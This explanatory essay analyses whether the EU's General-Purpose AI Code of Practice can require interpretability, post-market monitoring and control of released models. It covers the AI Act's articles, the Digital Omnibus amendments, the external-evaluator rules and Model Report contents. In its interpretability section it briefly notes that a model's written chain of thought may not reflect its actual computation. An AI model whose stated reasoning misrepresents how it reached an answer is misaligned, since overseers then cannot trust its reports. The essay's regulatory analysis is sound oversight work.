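# Can a Code of Practice for AI Require Interpretability, Continuous Monitoring and Control After Release?

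## The AI Act's Code of Practice and the three demands made of it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), states these companies' duties in a few broad sentences. The Code turns those duties into steps that a company can carry out and a regulator can look for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

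The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter covers the records a provider keeps about a model, and the Copyright chapter covers the use of protected works. The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest and applies only to the most capable models. A company that has signed this chapter (a signatory) writes a Framework, which sets out how it assesses and mitigates large-scale risks. Before releasing a model, it also writes a Model Report on that model's risks and safeguards. It sends both documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

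The Code demands many documents, and critics asked during the drafting whether it could demand anything more. That depends on what the Act requires and on how much legal weight a voluntary code can carry.

### The models and the duties

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all qualify. Under the Act, ChatGPT itself is an AI system, meaning a product that runs on a model. The distinction matters because models and systems are subject to different duties and enforcement powers.

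Some general-purpose models also carry "systemic risk", a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), though a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

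Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must write technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform companies that build on it, unless the model carries systemic risk.

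Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a record of that testing;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
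- (c) track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay;
- (d) ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 does not mention a model's inner workings. It also contains no express duty to monitor a model continuously or to keep the means of withdrawing it. Most of the room for new requirements is in point (b), because "mitigate" leaves the method open and "use" continues after release. Anyone who wants a code to require something new will usually start there.

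These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What a code of practice is in law

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A provider may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest doing this with a gap analysis that compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, is therefore still bound by the Act and must show its compliance by other means.

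By the Code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could follow every measure and still be found to have failed to mitigate a systemic risk. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself an infringement of the Act, and the Commission could fine a signatory on that ground only if it showed that the failure infringed Article 53 or 55. The Commission must still take commitments in a code into account when it sets the amount of any fine.

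A harmonised standard does more for a provider that follows it than a code does. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and compliance with one creates a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must treat the provider as meeting the duties the standard covers unless the regulator can show otherwise. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on codes only until a harmonised standard is published.

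Common rules are the third instrument, and the only one of the three that is compulsory for companies. Article 56(9) lets the Commission adopt them by implementing act if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Member states' representatives vote on the draft. Neither condition holds at present, because the Code arrived in time and the Commission judged it adequate on 1 August 2025. However, the deadline seems to apply only to the first condition, so a later finding of inadequacy would probably still allow the Commission to adopt common rules. Under Article 41, the Commission may also adopt "common specifications" where the standards bodies fail to deliver, and those do carry a presumption of conformity.

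Until July 2026, Article 56(6) also allowed the Commission to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union", according to the old text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act never defined general validity, but on a natural reading it would have made the Code more than a promise by the companies that signed it.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power by replacing the whole paragraph. The amending law was the first formal set of changes to the Act since its adoption, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records. Its best-known effect was to postpone the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which the AI Office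 and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, previously did together. The Commission takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, publishes its assessment and keeps evaluating whether the code achieves its objectives.

The lawmakers explained in recital 41 (available on EUR-Lex) that codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity", so formal approval is not strictly necessary. They added that providers should be able to rely on any code the Commission has assessed as adequate. In the same recital, they withdrew the Commission's power to impose a binding template for high-risk systems' post-market monitoring plans and replaced it with guidance that includes a voluntary template.

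The change left some drafting problems. Article 53(4), which the Omnibus did not amend, still refers to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. Recital 41 resolves the inconsistency in substance, but a recital only guides interpretation. Recital 41 also cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, where the lawmakers evidently meant Article 55(2).

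The Commission can no longer declare the Code generally valid and so extend its demands to companies that have not signed it. To reach those companies, it must rely on Article 55 directly or use one of the slower instruments. The Code's demands do not bind them but can still influence them, because the Commission may use the Code as a benchmark when it assesses their "alternative means" of compliance.

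### What the Commission can do to a provider

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has been able to use its main powers since 2 August 2026.

- Under Article 91 it may request the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information that it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92 it may evaluate the model itself, with access through an interface or deeper technical means including source code, if the information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk.
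- Under Article 93 it may request that a provider take measures to comply, mitigate a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101 it may fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement or for failing to meet a request under the other three articles.

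Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, pointed out that under these articles a company can be fined solely for refusing an information request, and that the powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The AI Office has already sent its first information requests. The fines are well below the Act's maximum, which is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited AI practices in the consolidated *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* of 27 July 2026.

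The Omnibus also created tougher powers, but they apply to the Act's duties for AI systems, not its duties for models. Where the same corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a system that runs on it, the AI Office now supervises the system too, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and policing. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal them. The AI Office may also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Failing to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55 breaches a duty about models, so in those cases the Commission is limited to its powers under Articles 91 to 93 and 101.

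### "Beyond documentation"

In spring 2025, when the Code was in its third draft, Katalina Hernández urged researchers on LessWrong, an online forum where many people working on AI safety write, to respond to a Commission consultation. The consultation, open until 22 May, was on guidelines for the same part of the Act that the Code covers, including which models count as general-purpose, how to estimate training compute, and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. One topic she suggested was how the Code could embed safety standards "beyond documentation", for example through "commitments to research mechanistic transparency, continuous monitoring, and post-deployment control mechanisms". She feared that vague duties would lead to compliance for show if nobody challenged them. Some who replied doubted that a code should prescribe interpretability at all.

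Her sentence could mean that signatories would commit to *research* on all three subjects, or that they would research the first and put the other two in place. The second reading is more useful to test. Providers already know how to monitor a released model and cut off access to it, at least when it runs on their own servers, so a promise only to study these things would require little of them.

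On that reading, there are three separate demands. Interpretability requires a provider to investigate how its model produces outputs internally, well enough for the findings to support claims about the model's safety. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, and it would serve the policy aim Hernández calls "mechanistic transparency". Reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, is not enough by itself, because that text may not reflect the underlying computation.

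Continuous monitoring, which the Code calls post-market monitoring, means that a provider keeps gathering evidence about a model's capabilities, uses and harms from when it places the model on the market until the model is retired. Even a thorough evaluation before launch would not be enough on its own.

Post-deployment control is a provider's ability to restrict, correct, withdraw or recall a model after release. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. Recalling a system means getting it back from those who deploy it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawing it means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Article 93 uses the same verbs for models, without separate definitions.

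Hernández's phrase "beyond documentation" also needs a more precise definition before anyone can apply it to a clause. A provider meets a documentation duty by producing, keeping or handing over a record. Measure 1.1 of the Transparency chapter is a clear example. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the signatory completes a standard form about the model before release, keeps it up to date and preserves it for at least ten years. A provider meets a substantive duty only by doing something to the model or its use, or by reaching a stated result. Records alone cannot satisfy Measure 4.2 of the Safety and Security chapter, which allows a signatory to proceed with development and deployment only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must act, for instance by restricting use, strengthening its safeguards or taking the model off the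 market.

The distinction is useful, but it does not separate weak duties from strong ones. Measure 4.2 is substantive, yet each signatory writes its own criteria for what counts as acceptable, so a lax company could easily comply. A record-keeping duty, meanwhile, may give the AI Office its only evidence that something went wrong. Some duties are of both kinds, such as Article 55(1)(a), which requires adversarial testing and a record of it.

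Calling a demand "substantive" therefore proves little about its worth. Three questions are more useful for judging demands for interpretability, monitoring and control. The first is whether Article 53 or 55 supports the demand, or whether it would create a duty that the EU's lawmakers never enacted. The second is whether the AI Office or an independent tester can check compliance without relying on the provider's word. The third is what follows a breach, given that the Code itself carries no penalty and the Commission can fine a provider only under the Act.

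## How far the Code may go beyond the Act: the dispute over outside evaluators

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but it does not say that anyone outside the company must take part. The Code requires outside evaluators, and companies resisted this throughout the drafting, partly because of the burden and partly because they thought the drafters were adding a duty that the Act does not contain. Whether this legal objection is right matters here because a company could also raise it against a clause on interpretability, monitoring or control.

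### From the first draft to the final text

Under the first draft, of 14 November 2024, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not yet provide for such audits. Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, noted in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that few independent experts could do the work. She suggested that governments' AI safety institutes might do some of it if they agreed to recognise one another's results.

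The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 limited the requirement to two cases. A provider needed outside assessors for a risk if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market. It also needed them if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the work required material sensitive to national security. If a provider searched in good faith but found no assessor, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why in the Model Report.

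The drafters said providers had feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company would in practice need an outsider's consent to launch. They answered that the Model Report was due only at release and that a provider could disagree with its assessors as long as it recorded the disagreement. According to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, organisations concerned with long-term risks from AI still wanted mandatory outside assessment rather than the softer version, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

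*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025 by the drafting chairs, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, made outside assessment the default for every systemic risk that a provider identified. It would apply from 2 November 2025, unless the model was at least as safe as one already on the market or the provider had safely derived it from such a model. The December draft already covered any model whose provider could not show that it added no risk, so the new default was not a reversal. More importantly, the March draft set more specific criteria for treating models as similar, such as benchmark scores no higher than the other model's. Under the December draft, models were similar if they matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect much the same risks from them. The March draft also required a provider without an assessor to count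 the gap as extra uncertainty when it judged whether a risk was acceptable.

The chairs also made concessions. They chose the November start date because stakeholders repeatedly said there were too few evaluators, and they confirmed that a provider could reject an evaluator who would not protect its trade secrets, even if no other qualified evaluator was available. The law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome".

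The final Code kept outside evaluation as the default and dropped the grace period, but it narrowed the outside evaluators' role. They now carry out only model evaluations, rather than the "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" in the March draft. The company alone estimates the overall risk and decides whether it is acceptable. This narrower role is closer to Article 55(1)(a), which requires model evaluation but does not mention an outside review of the provider's whole risk assessment.

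### The rule in Appendix 3.5

The final rule is in Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. For each systemic risk, the signatory must have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff. These tests are part of the full risk assessment that the signatory completes before release. The signatory repeats that assessment when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and normally every six months for its most capable models. It may reuse any part that is still appropriate.

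To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. An evaluator is "independent external" if it does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through management, and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The Code does not specify whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. An evaluator with many clients would probably count as independent, but one that earned most of its income from a single developer probably would not.

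The signatory must give evaluators adequate information, computing power and time, and the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Adequate access may extend to the model's internal computations. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs, or the model's responses to them, without the evaluators' express permission.

Two exemptions apply. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. Under Appendix 2, a reference model must meet three conditions:

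- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about how the model works and what it can do. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

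The new model must then raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks than a negligible margin of error allows, and have no known feature that would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. Because the comparison is made separately for each risk, a model that is better than its predecessor at hacking but not at biology could need outside evaluators only for cyber offence, and not for biological weapons. If a model later stops qualifying as a reference model, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

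This is a sensible way to avoid repeatedly testing minor variants, but a series of small changes could add up to a large one without an outside evaluator seeing any of the models. A signatory may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk, and once the new model has completed the process, it can itself become a reference model. The signatory must justify each comparison in its Model Report, but Appendix 2 does not require it to compare the latest model with the last one that outsiders tested. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for that comparison.

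The second exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identifies. The signatory must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report how it met the conditions. The AI Office can check the dates of a call and ask for the replies, but it would find it harder to tell whether the signatory offered terms that a serious evaluator could accept.

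The final text gives little basis for the fear of pre-approval. Even where neither exemption applies, an evaluator cannot block a release. The signatory must describe whether and how the evaluator's input informed its decision and attach any available report, subject to confidentiality. It may release the model against the evaluator's advice if it determines that the risks are acceptable under its own criteria. The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and has an interim report.

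### Access after release

Measure 3.5 has a separate rule for evaluators who study a model once it is on the market. As part of its post-market monitoring, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of them free access to the most capable released version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk in question, including both versions' chains of thought where these exist. The signatory publishes its criteria for selecting applicants and may set stricter ones for the less protected version.

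Earlier drafts had a similar programme but had no exemption for providers whose models resembled a safe one. The final Code adds that exemption, and partly makes up for it by also adding the chains of thought, which the March draft did not mention.

The signatory also promises not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. Suing a researcher would clearly be retaliation, and so presumably would closing the researcher's account. The protection lasts as long as the evaluators:

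- do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- do not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- do not deliberately endanger public safety and security;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under that procedure, the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. This limit falls between the 60 days in a suggested performance indicator in the December draft and the 30 days in the March draft. A longer delay is possible where it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code does not specify who decides this, so the first decision falls to the company, which has the most to lose from publication.

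Evaluators who test a model before release have weaker protection. The December draft allowed them, too, to report their results independently and guaranteed that they would not face retaliation, but Appendix 3.5 contains neither provision. Measure 7.4 requires signatories to respect evaluators' control over the publication of their findings, but only within existing confidentiality obligations, which a company can write into the contract. An evaluator who finds a problem before release may therefore be able to report it to the company, and to the AI Office through the Model Report, but not to the public.

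### The objection and the reply

Industry's legal objection was that mandatory outside assessment went beyond the scope of the Act. CSIS recorded this objection as early as the Code's second draft. Meta made the same complaint about the whole Code when it refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures going far beyond the Act, but he did not say which measures he meant.

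Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest, particularly on copyright. It must therefore show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The chapter xAI signed is the one that requires outside evaluation, which makes it harder to argue that this requirement is the Code's clearest excess.

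The drafters replied that the Act states the duties in general terms and the Code specifies how to meet them. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs described the Safety and Security chapter as specifying "a way of complying" with the duties for models with systemic risk. The word "a" matters because, if the Code describes one way among several, a detail that is not in the Act is not an extra duty. A company that dislikes the detail can leave the Code and prove compliance another way.

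That answer is legally correct but slightly understates the pressure on companies outside the Code, because the Commission may still use it as a benchmark for them. Adding requirements to the Code therefore gives these companies more to explain. Meta is free to test its models only with its own staff, but it should expect the Commission to ask why that is enough.

### What the wording of the Act supports

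Article 55(1)(a) does not specify who must run the evaluations it requires. Recital 114, on which the drafters relied in December 2024, refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The word "or" seems to leave the choice to companies, but the drafters can argue that "as appropriate" implies that internal testing will not always be enough and that somebody has to determine when. Annex XI, which lists what technical documentation must contain, leaves this unresolved because it requires a description of "internal and/or external" adversarial testing where applicable.

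Other parts of the Act favour the companies because they show that lawmakers wrote compulsory outside checks into the text when they wanted them. Article 43 requires a notified body, an independent certifier, to assess certain biometric systems before they go on sale. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. Article 55 has no comparable provision, so it would be odd to read it as imposing a general duty to hire outside evaluators.

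The companies are right that the Act's wording contains no general duty of outside evaluation, but wrong to conclude that a voluntary code may not include one. Under Article 56(2)(d), codes should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, and the choice of who runs a test is an ordinary example of a procedure. The Code also applies the requirement only where a model may add risk, and excuses a company that cannot find an evaluator, which is a fair attempt to define "as appropriate".

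The difference would matter in a dispute over a fine. Suppose a company tests a new model thoroughly with its own experts and never contacts an outside evaluator. Since ignoring Appendix 3.5 is not itself an infringement, the Commission would have to show that the evaluation fell short of the state of the art, or that the company failed to assess or mitigate a risk. Its case would be strong if the internal team lacked the relevant expertise or had missed something an outsider later found, but weak if the team was competent and kept good records.

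The limit would matter even more if the Commission replaced the Code with binding common rules. Those rules would be an implementing act, which under EU law may specify how to carry out a duty but may not add to the law it implements. Companies could then ask the EU courts to annul a compulsory version of Appendix 3.5. The Commission would have a better chance of defending that version if it kept the exemptions and let providers show that internal testing was equally good.

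The same reasoning gives a rough guide to other demands. A clause can rest on Article 55 if it requires a provider to do something to its own model, or to find something out about it, in order to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. On that basis:

- **Evaluator access after release** has good support, because Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's use, and outside testing is one way to find them.
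- **Continuous monitoring** has better support still, since recital 114 mentions post-market monitoring by name.
- **The means to restrict or withdraw a model** can count as mitigation, at least where the provider still controls access.
- **Interpretability** can rest on Article 55(1)(a) where a method belongs to the state of the art and helps to evaluate a particular risk. A duty to fund research in general, unconnected to any model, cannot.

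The EU would need new legislation to require approval from an evaluator or the AI Office before a model is released, because the Act has no such licensing step for general-purpose models. It would also need legislation to impose duties on companies that are not model providers. The December draft came close to this by requiring signatories to make their licensees evaluate models to the signatory's own standard, which CSIS criticised as a de facto new obligation for those businesses. The final Code has no such rule. Full legal protection for researchers would also need legislation, since a signatory can promise not to sue them but cannot shield them from prosecution or third-party claims.

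### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In September 2026 two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised a form of outside scrutiny that the Code does not require. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

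An evaluator who works inside a company could see more than Appendix 3.5 guarantees. Under the appendix, outsiders test a model for a particular assessment, often for about a month. Someone embedded in the company might follow the model through training, notice which tests the staff abandoned, and hear the arguments before a release. But working that closely with a developer also makes it harder to stay independent. To count under Appendix 3.5, embedded evaluators would still have to be financially independent, free of company control, and expert in each risk they covered.

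The larger difference is that a company can withdraw a pledge. It decides whom to admit, what they may see and when the arrangement ends. If Anthropic or OpenAI dropped its evaluators, the Commission could not fine it for that alone. Their pledges also do not bind Meta, xAI or anyone else. A legal duty would apply to every provider it covered, and a regulator could enforce it against a company that no longer wanted to comply.

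The Code offers a way to make the pledges firmer. A signatory undertakes to carry out the processes and measures in its Framework. If Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the embedded evaluators into theirs, they would have to record any failure to follow through in their Framework assessments, which take place at least once a year. They could still remove the evaluators from their Frameworks, but would have to log the change, explain it and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

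The pledges could also affect companies that made none. Article 55 ties evaluation to the state of the art, which depends partly on what leading developers do. If embedded evaluators prove useful and several companies adopt them, the Commission will find it easier to argue that purely internal testing is inadequate. It would need evidence of how the evaluators work in practice before it could base that argument on the two pledges made so far.

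## What the Code's documents show and what they leave unproved

An outside evaluator may study a model for only a few weeks. For the rest of the model's time on the market, the AI Office depends largely on the company's own documents. Critics feared that companies would comply only for show. Whether they were right depends on what the documents contain and whether anyone can check them.

### The form and the Model Report

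The *Model Documentation Form* belongs to the Transparency chapter and covers general-purpose models with or without systemic risk. It is essentially a data sheet where the company enters the model's name and versions, release dates, architecture, number of parameters, licence, intended uses, sources of training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Most descriptions are short, and the form recommends 20 words on the architecture and 400 on the training process.

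Companies that build on the model receive the entries meant for them without a regulator's involvement. The AI Office and national authorities see theirs only after the AI Office requests them. The request must state its legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary. A signatory may record the same information in another format, according to the *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of the rules hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

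The form has little on dangerous capabilities or safeguards, which the Model Report covers. The core of that report, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, is Measure 7.2. The signatory must give a detailed justification for accepting the model's systemic risks, including its safety margins. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Most of the remaining contents support or qualify this argument:

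- **Measure 7.1** covers the model itself: its versions, its uses (including in developing or overseeing other models), and how the company intends it to behave, with the standing instructions that it receives before a user's first message.
- **Measure 7.3** covers the evidence: all evaluation results relevant to the risks, how staff ran and scored the tests, how the risks compare with and without safeguards, and the safeguards' limitations. It also asks how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.
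- **Measure 7.4** covers available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers.
- **Measure 7.5** covers developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient architecture or a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

The signatory must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough for an official to see what a test looked like and whether the scoring makes sense, but too few to reveal much about rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, five random samples have a 23% chance of including at least one case, and an official would need 59 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office may ask for a "sufficiently large number" of additional samples. But the signatory draws the samples, so the AI Office would need the full set of transcripts to check that they are random.

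A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include new tools for the model, a serious incident or near miss, and an advance in testing methods. If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. If the update has another cause, the signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them.

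Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. The Code does not specify what happens if the release of the more capable model is delayed.

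The AI Office normally receives the first report by the time of release, and each update within five business days of the company approving it internally. A company that takes a long time to approve an update therefore postpones the deadline. The company may redact only what national security laws require it to.

More detailed records remain with the company. Under Measure 10.1, it keeps descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into products, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and provides them on request. It must also keep track of its key decisions about risk and its reasons for choosing particular methods. The measure sets the ten-year period before it mentions these decisions, so it is unclear whether the period covers them. This is unfortunate, because someone investigating an old release would probably want the reasons for it most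 of all.

The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer, or a Framework summary if all its models are similarly safe or safer. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised these limits because they reduce public scrutiny. The criticism is fair, since the signatory makes the first judgement about what is necessary and has an interest in publishing little.

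### How a record can constrain a company

A company must commit to criteria for acceptable risk before it knows how its next model will perform. Its Framework must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company may amend its Framework, so CSET slightly overstated the effect of this requirement when it argued that companies cannot adjust their risk tolerance flexibly just before a release. But the company must log every change with a date, so loosening its criteria a week before a launch would leave a dated record.

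The company then applies its criteria to a particular model. Suppose it reports that the model gives novices no significant help in making a biological weapon, because novices who used it in a trial did no better than those who used a search engine, and because its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests. It adds that this argument would fail if users found a reliable way around the filters. Officials can test these specific claims by requesting the trial data, comparing them with an outside evaluator's report, or having the model evaluated under Article 92. If a working bypass appears online, the company can hardly claim that nothing relevant has changed, because it has already said that a reliable bypass would defeat its argument.

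Article 101 also allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, up to the same maximum as for other infringements. The wording seems to tie this power to requests under Article 91, so a false statement in a Model Report that a provider sent only because the Code required it might escape this penalty. The AI Office could deal with this by formally requesting the report, or the data behind its main claims, under Article 91. A provider that repeated the false statement would then clearly risk a fine.

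Even without a fine, a company that has to report must do some of the work the report describes. It cannot honestly report evaluation results without running evaluations, or explain the limits of its safeguards without looking for them. Some evidence also disappears unless somebody records it at the time, as the Code's drafters noted about serious incidents.

Another argument for documentation is that it keeps governments informed before a crisis. If officials first heard of a dangerous capability when a company called for help, they would have to decide what to do while the company was still gathering basic facts. Under the Code, the AI Office should already have an account of the model's capabilities, safeguards and security. It should also have the estimate that every Framework must include of when the company will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far. Other governments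 could ask the company for the same documents, which would already be written.

This is a good reason to require the documents even if the Commission rarely fines anyone. The reason is weaker for a model that a company keeps for its own use. The Framework must account for such models, but the Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the EU market. A company that used its most powerful system only for internal research might never have to write a Model Report for it.

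### What the company still decides

Because Measure 7.3 requires a company to report all relevant results, the company may not leave out a bad score from a test that bears on a systemic risk. It can still avoid the bad score by not running the test. The Code limits this freedom by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations, open-ended testing and, in many cases, outside evaluators. But the company initially decides what counts as state of the art, and it may estimate a risk in a single word such as "moderate". A report can therefore contain every required heading and still give officials little they can test.

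Published Frameworks show how much this matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' Frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

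Much of the problem was vague wording. Companies left unclear who had the final decision, or wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, a commitment that an official cannot show they broke. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the Frameworks worked better for companies' own planning than for holding them to account.

Their scores do not measure compliance with the Code. The benchmark comes from industries with decades more experience, and the scores reflect what companies commit to in documents, which may differ from what they do. The study also gives a reason to keep demanding documents, because a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Since the Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, the AI Office can ask a company why it has not made a commitment that a competitor has already published.

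Companies revised their Frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, so some of these scores are probably out of date. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded companies on evidence up to 3 June, though not every expert graded every subject. Anthropic received a B- for its Framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. The index found that several companies had published fuller Frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

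Meta, which refused to sign the Code, thus did better than xAI and Mistral, which both signed the Safety and Security chapter. This does not prove that either signatory broke the Code, because the panel graded public material, while a signatory must give its full Framework only to the AI Office and may be exempt from publishing a summary. But it does show that the public can learn little about the quality of a company's safety planning from whether it signed.

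The index also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Stelling and colleagues had already found Frameworks that became weaker without a clear explanation. The Code requires companies to log and explain every change, but they can still weaken their promises as long as their Frameworks meet the Code's standards.

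The two assessments agree on the main weaknesses, but they are not fully independent, because the index used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Both depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute said it could not verify individual claims and had to assume official reports were truthful. Outsiders can check even less of the Model Reports, since the full versions go to the AI Office and the Code guarantees at most a published summary. Only the AI Office can judge how complete the full reports are, unless companies release them voluntarily.

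### Matching the report to the model in use

Even an accurate report describes a model at one point in time. Companies keep changing their products, for example by training the model further, rewriting its standing instructions, replacing a safety filter or sending some requests to a cheaper version. In their August preprint *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) used the title phrase for undisclosed changes that materially affect users. They asked whether an outsider could tell that the model on offer was the one tested in the published safety evaluation.

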